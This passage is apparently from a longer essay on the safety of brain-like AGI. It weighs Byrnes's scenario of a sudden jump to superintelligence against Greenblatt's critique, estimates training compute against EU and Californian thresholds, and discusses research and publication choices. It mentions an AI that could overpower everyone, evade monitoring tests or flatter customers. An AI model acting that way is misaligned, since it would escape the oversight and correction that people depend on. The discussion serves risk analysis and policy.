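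Progress in interpreting artificial networks has weakened the second objection most. Researchers now use sparse autoencoders to split a network's activity into many simpler features, and have other LLMs label the features and check the labels. If a person needed an hour for each of 5 million features, the work would take about 2,500 working years, but many LLMs could do it quickly. A label can also indicate how strengthening a feature will change the model's behavior. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, and the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge.

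Automatic labelling also helps with the third and fourth objections. A developer can inspect a copy of a running AGI while the original keeps working, so inspection needn't slow anything down if the company pays for the extra computers. The results would still go out of date, which would matter more if the AGI's goals changed faster than the labelling system could read them. Nobody can measure this before such an AGI exists.

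The first objection is the hardest to answer. A feature labelled "flattery" might show that the AGI is flattering a customer without revealing the thousands of small judgments that make the flattery effective, or the goal it serves. An unwanted ability may also be hard to remove once found. Mineault and colleagues note that deleting the units involved in a behaviour often fails, because a network can have several ways of producing it.

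### The same findings make AI more capable

Mineault and colleagues prefer research that improves safety without greatly increasing what AI can do. Some brain-inspired work seems to do this. The simulated eye made an image network more robust and left its accuracy on clean pictures about the same. But robustness is partly a capability too, since a robot that can see in fog is more useful for almost any purpose, including military ones. The speech models fine-tuned on brain scans mainly became more capable. Zador's sequence of tasks is meant to help AI learn from less data, which is one of the main things companies hope to get from the brain.

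Inferring loss functions is the hardest to classify. Byrnes defends studying the social drives on the grounds that they hardly affect intelligence, but this defence doesn't cover the brain's other loss functions. A project that looked for all of them would also find the curiosity drive and perhaps the signals that train different parts of the cortex, which could make an AGI more capable. Researchers might well find these first, because companies would pay for them and because the roadmap lists social instincts and affection among the drives that neuroscientists understand least.

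The roadmap also recommends better instruments for recording from brains, but their makers can't control what others use them to discover. Without a large investment, these instruments may arrive too late to affect the safety of the leading AI systems. The number of neurons researchers can record at once has doubled about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At that rate, it grows at least 75-fold in the time it takes the number of neurons recorded with electrodes to double.

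## Could it arrive suddenly and escape regulation?

Regulators can examine an AI system, and its makers can correct it, only if somebody notices it before it becomes too capable to control. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI might not leave them enough time. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that a small group will find the algorithm that LLMs lack, and that their system will go from unimpressive to superintelligent within two years, perhaps within a week. People who write about AI risk call such a jump "foom".

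### From obscure to superhuman

In Byrnes's scenario, researchers spend years experimenting with small models of how the cortex learns. LLMs do better at everything these models can do, so hardly anyone pays attention. He compares this with probabilistic programming today (a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty), which has some enthusiasts and a few niche uses. Then one group gets the algorithm nearly right, and its system does something impressive for the first time, such as useful AI research. Byrnes guesses that going from there to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years, or at most two years for a team of fifteen. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a forecast based on LLMs, has the same step taking millions of person-years.

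His main reason is that he expects intelligence to have a fairly simple core, partly because the genome is so small. He also thinks most of the work would come early, because a brain-like system couldn't start by imitating human text and would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. Once it could reach human level, a little more research and a longer training run should take it further. Its makers could give it more neurons than a person has, run it faster, make it care more about ideas than about gossip, or merge what many copies had learned. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look for the brain's solution in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. The AI wouldn't need to improve itself, though doing so might shorten the last stretch.

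Byrnes also guesses that a system as capable and as fast as a person would need only about one gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch. Training on one card might take many months, so he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could repeat it.

Such a jump would be dangerous even if more careful developers already had well-behaved AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has suggested that well-behaved AIs could gradually use up the opportunities a dangerous one would need, such as gaps in markets or computers with weak security. Byrnes thinks this works only if abilities rise slowly. A system far cleverer than its predecessors would find opportunities they had missed, and might be able to overpower everyone if it chose to. Its makers also couldn't count on an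 earlier version to solve alignment. Byrnes thinks that by the time a version was clever enough to help, it would find it easier to invent superintelligence.

Most of the numbers in this scenario rest on Byrnes's judgement. He bases the hardware figure on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he prefaces the 0 to 30 person-years with "I dunno". He says the new kind of AI will "probably" arrive in 5 to 25 years, or between about 2030 and 2050, but adds that nobody knows. The hardware figure is the easiest to compare with other people's work.

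### Thirty years of thinking

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and considered four ways of estimating the answer. One is to add up the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts. To use round numbers for illustration, if 10¹⁴ synapses each receive one pulse a second, and a computer needs ten operations to imitate the effect of a pulse, imitating them all takes 10¹⁵ operations a second. Another is to take a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up. A third starts from the brain's energy supply and the least energy that physics allows a computer to use. The fourth, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, is based on how much information passes between parts of the brain.

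He concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does. He found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that a machine would also need enough memory and fast enough connections.

Those figures are for running a brain-like program. To get a rough figure for training one, multiply by the time a person spends learning. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is

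10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Some AI laws also measure training in operations. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The middle estimate for a human lifetime is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one.

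The answer depends heavily on which figure in Carlsmith's range is right. The costs below assume that an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Real training often runs at less than half the chip's full speed, so the true costs would be at least double.

| Operations per second to match a brain | Total over 30 years | Cost of renting H100s | EU threshold (10²⁵) | Californian threshold (10²⁶) |
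|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | $6,000 | far below | far below |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | $560,000 | below | below |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | $56 million | above | about level |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | $560 billion | far above | far above |

Byrnes's guess is near the top of the table. He expects training to need less than a thousandth of the computing that went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained around then, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². Ten H100s could do that many in 23 days at full speed, which roughly fits his figure of a couple of weeks. A gaming card with a fifth of an H100's speed would need about three years.

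So the scenario with one gaming card requires the brain's computation to be near the low end of the range Carlsmith finds plausible. But even at the middle estimate, a university or a small startup could afford the training run, and neither threshold would apply to it.

The calculation also assumes that engineers find an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. Ryan Greenblatt, who disputes Byrnes's scenario in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks early versions might need a thousand times as much computing as a human lifetime to match top experts. A thousand times 10²⁴ is 10²⁷, which is above both thresholds. The requirement could also be lower than 10²⁴, because a person spends much of those thirty years asleep or doing things she already knows how to do, and engineers may find more efficient methods than evolution did.

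### What the thresholds miss

A compute threshold is useful when more capable systems reliably take more computing to train. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using one only as a first filter for models that might be risky and deserve closer testing, and updating it as the technology changes. This is sensible, but a threshold set for chatbots would miss a brain-like system that took too little computing to reach it.

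The compute threshold is also becoming less reliable for LLMs. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with under 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had already left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside regulation. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

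Lowering the threshold that far would bring in more LLMs but still miss the middle estimate for a brain. A threshold of 10²² would cover Byrnes's guess, but also many ordinary programs. Regulators already face pressure to raise the threshold instead. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, points out that regulators must either handle such large numbers or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would make it even easier for a brain-like system to stay below it.

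Kaplan would rather combine several checks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists tests of what a finished model can do and whether it can evade monitoring, independent auditors working at the companies, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up research. These checks would work better than a compute threshold for a company that regulators already know about, but they would do little about a group of fifteen people whose system has shown no impressive results. Test results would also go out of date if the system kept learning.

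International agreements have a similar problem. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) discusses a proposal called Plan A, under which companies could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every computing cluster big enough to exploit them. Going by Kaplan's figures, smaller, unwatched clusters may already be enough, or soon will be. A commenter cautions that Kaplan was speaking of most Claude models, and that the largest could still have used more than 10²⁶.

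Byrnes thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where all the giant data centres were and what they were running. He is a little more hopeful about other measures, such as a public assurance that AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, and perhaps changes to liability. But he doesn't expect any of these to stop a small group.

### Would there be a warning?

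Valuable technologies rarely improve enormously because of one insight that people could have had years earlier. Byrnes accepts this but offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The chain reaction is the best comparison, because physicists couldn't have produced one before they understood the nucleus, and AI researchers may likewise be missing some piece of theory. But it supports his scenario only in part, because an important insight can come as a surprise and still need a huge amount of work afterwards. After the discovery of fission in 1938, it took over six years and more than 100,000 workers to build a bomb.

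Similarly, Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet it took many years of research to make LLMs as good as they are. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replied that this history is somewhat misleading. To the extent that LLMs did improve through a long series of better algorithms, he thinks it was because they rely on data and computing in a way that a brain-like system wouldn't. He may be right, but nobody can confirm it without having the brain-like algorithm, and the first working version of anything engineers build is usually inefficient.

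Greenblatt therefore expects a warning. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much larger cluster will train a worse version that can automate big parts of AI research. He uses Go to estimate how long AI might take to pass through the range of human ability. AlphaZero gained perhaps two to four standard deviations (a measure of how widely players' abilities vary) for each tenfold increase in computing. If a skilled player is two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above it, AlphaZero would have needed around 30 to 300 times as much computing to get from the first level to the second.

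A well-funded company could find 300 times as much computing fairly quickly if it started with ten chips. But Greenblatt expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when it is matching top experts. If that rate held for the whole 5.5, the factor would be

10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 40,000

A developer that started at 10²⁴ operations would then need about 4 × 10²⁸, more than a thousand times what it took to train GPT-4. At that rate, developers couldn't reach superintelligence until they had better algorithms or a lot more chips, which would give people time to notice it coming.

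Byrnes argues that if extra speed, size and copies are easy to add, slow progress would need some other bottleneck, one that lets the system do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years. He can't think of one. Greenblatt answers that a first version might learn a thousand times less efficiently than a brain, and that closing that gap could take years, even with the neuroscience literature to help.

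Another argument is that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many separate improvements, and engineers should see some benefit from copying a few of them. But engineers don't have to copy them in the order evolution found them. As one commenter pointed out, someone who copied a modern steam engine part by part might have nothing that worked until the last part was added. Byrnes replies that partial versions will work, but only on tasks that LLMs already do better, so nobody will be impressed.

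If that reply is right, a warning depends on what people look for. A program that spoke like a six-year-old would be far less useful than Claude, but if it had learned from only a six-year-old's few years of conversation, it would be one of the most important results in AI. People would ignore it if they compared only finished abilities, without measuring how much data each one took to learn. BabyLM already tests language models in roughly this way.

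The search is also less obscure than Byrnes expected. Flourish, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, which are all looking for something better than LLMs, have raised over $2.5 billion between them. Companies with that much money can train an inefficient early version on thousands of chips, so the first version seems more likely to appear on a large cluster, as Greenblatt suggests, than in a basement. Their rivals and investors will be watching too. But the method could still become cheap later and spread to people with far less money.

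### If LLMs get there first

LLMs might become superintelligent before anyone finds the brain's algorithm, or they might find it themselves. Byrnes expects neither, though he accepts that people should plan for both. The second possibility has become easier to imagine since he wrote. Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August 2026 and has taken some part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

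If an LLM found the algorithm, it would probably happen inside a large company that regulators already watch. That would be safer than a discovery by an unknown group, because the company would have safety staff and the government would know which company to contact. Progress after the discovery might also be faster, since thousands of agents could start improving the algorithm the same day.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks it may not matter much for timing whether LLMs are enough. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he answers people who say that AGI needs a new kind of AI and must therefore be far away. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough came a years ago, the chance that the next one of the same size comes within t years is

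t / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old when he wrote. That gives a 50% chance of something equally important within nine years and a 25% chance within three, since 3 / (9 + 3) = ¼. For a breakthrough as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. He thinks these estimates may be too low, because there are far more AI researchers now and AI is starting to help them.

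By the same formula, with a = 9, there is a 36% chance of a breakthrough within 5 years and a 74% chance within 25. That leaves only a 38% chance that it comes between 5 and 25 years from now, the range that Byrnes calls probable. But the formula uses almost no information, and we can't use it to predict whether the next breakthrough will be the one that AGI needs. AI went through several breakthroughs between the first neural networks and the transformer. Alexander's estimate is a good reason not to assume that AGI is decades away, but it is a weak basis for predicting when AGI will arrive.

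He agrees with Byrnes that a new kind of AI could come soon, but he doesn't expect a jump. He thinks the big companies won't risk much on alternatives as long as LLMs keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects them to spend a few months trying ideas they already have. One will work, they will run it on all the computing power they built for LLMs, and progress will continue from where it left off at about the same rate.

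Byrnes already rejected this kind of extrapolation in his 2025 post. Different learning algorithms get different amounts of ability from the same computing power, and he sees no reason why a new one should continue the old curve. If he is right about the hardware, the data centres built for LLMs would make the jump bigger, because a company could run a huge number of human-level systems as soon as it had one. Alexander's smooth continuation requires the new algorithm to start out only slightly better than LLMs. A company that switched as soon as the new algorithm overtook LLMs would probably see only a slight improvement at first, but the algorithm could still improve much faster after that.

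### What to study first

Because brain-like AI might arrive without warning, Byrnes wants the safety work done while the technology still seems irrelevant, including working out how to give such a system good motives and how to test it in a sealed environment. He would also like neuroscientists to explain the brain's innate drives before anyone explains how the cortex learns.

The gap between the two discoveries is what matters here. If researchers understood the cortical algorithm in 2040 and the social drives in 2050 (both dates are invented), then for ten years people could build a capable AGI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Moving scientists from the cortex to the hypothalamus could shorten the gap by delaying the first discovery and hastening the second. Extra money for all of neuroscience might bring both dates forward by five years, leaving the gap unchanged and giving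 everyone less time to prepare.

Doctors need research on the cortex to understand dementia, epilepsy and stroke, so holding it back would do harm. A funder can avoid most of that conflict by adding money for research on the brain's drives instead of cutting anything. The hardest cases are projects whose main purpose is to extract a learning algorithm for AI, and these projects attract private investors.

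### What to publish

Scientists normally publish what they find, as the team that explained learning in the elephantnose fish did in 2026. But if scientists published an equally complete account of learning in the human cortex, tens of thousands of groups could start building on it at once. Keeping it secret would prevent outsiders from assessing the danger or working out how to align the resulting systems. Byrnes sees no comfortable choice. A group that was far ahead and very good at keeping secrets could use its lead to test its system slowly, but he thinks this would gain months at best.

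He doesn't expect governments to prevent publication. The early work consists of small models that researchers post online with their code, and he finds it hard to imagine officials classifying them like nuclear secrets. The United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway, and courts later ruled the restrictions unconstitutional.

That leaves the decision mostly to individual researchers. Byrnes keeps quiet about what LLMs are missing but writes at length about social drives, which fits the order he recommends. Other researchers could do the same without anyone's permission. Those who make a worrying discovery could still ask a few critics to check it privately before deciding whether to publish.

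### Do campaigns against LLMs help?

People who want to slow AI down mostly campaign against LLMs. Byrnes fears that this helps the researchers he worries about most, those working on a replacement for LLMs, because they can tell the campaigners that they dislike LLMs too. He says that nearly everyone he can think of who does this work already describes it in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He thinks they have sincerely persuaded themselves, and he expects them to persuade regulators too.

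Byrnes also replies on the campaigners' behalf that people have warned about AGI in general terms since Alan Turing, some 75 years ago, and that almost nobody listened until the warnings were about chatbots they could see for themselves. He has no real answer to this.

His evidence is a few examples of how researchers describe their work. He has no figures on whether campaigns have caused anyone to change fields, and money seems a more likely cause. Flourish attracts investors by promising AI that uses as little power as a laptop, which would appeal to them even without protests against LLMs. Still, campaigners could easily avoid endorsing such projects by opposing the building of superhuman AI by any method until someone knows how to control it. Byrnes expects this message to delay AGI only slightly, but he supports it because it might also bring more people into safety research.
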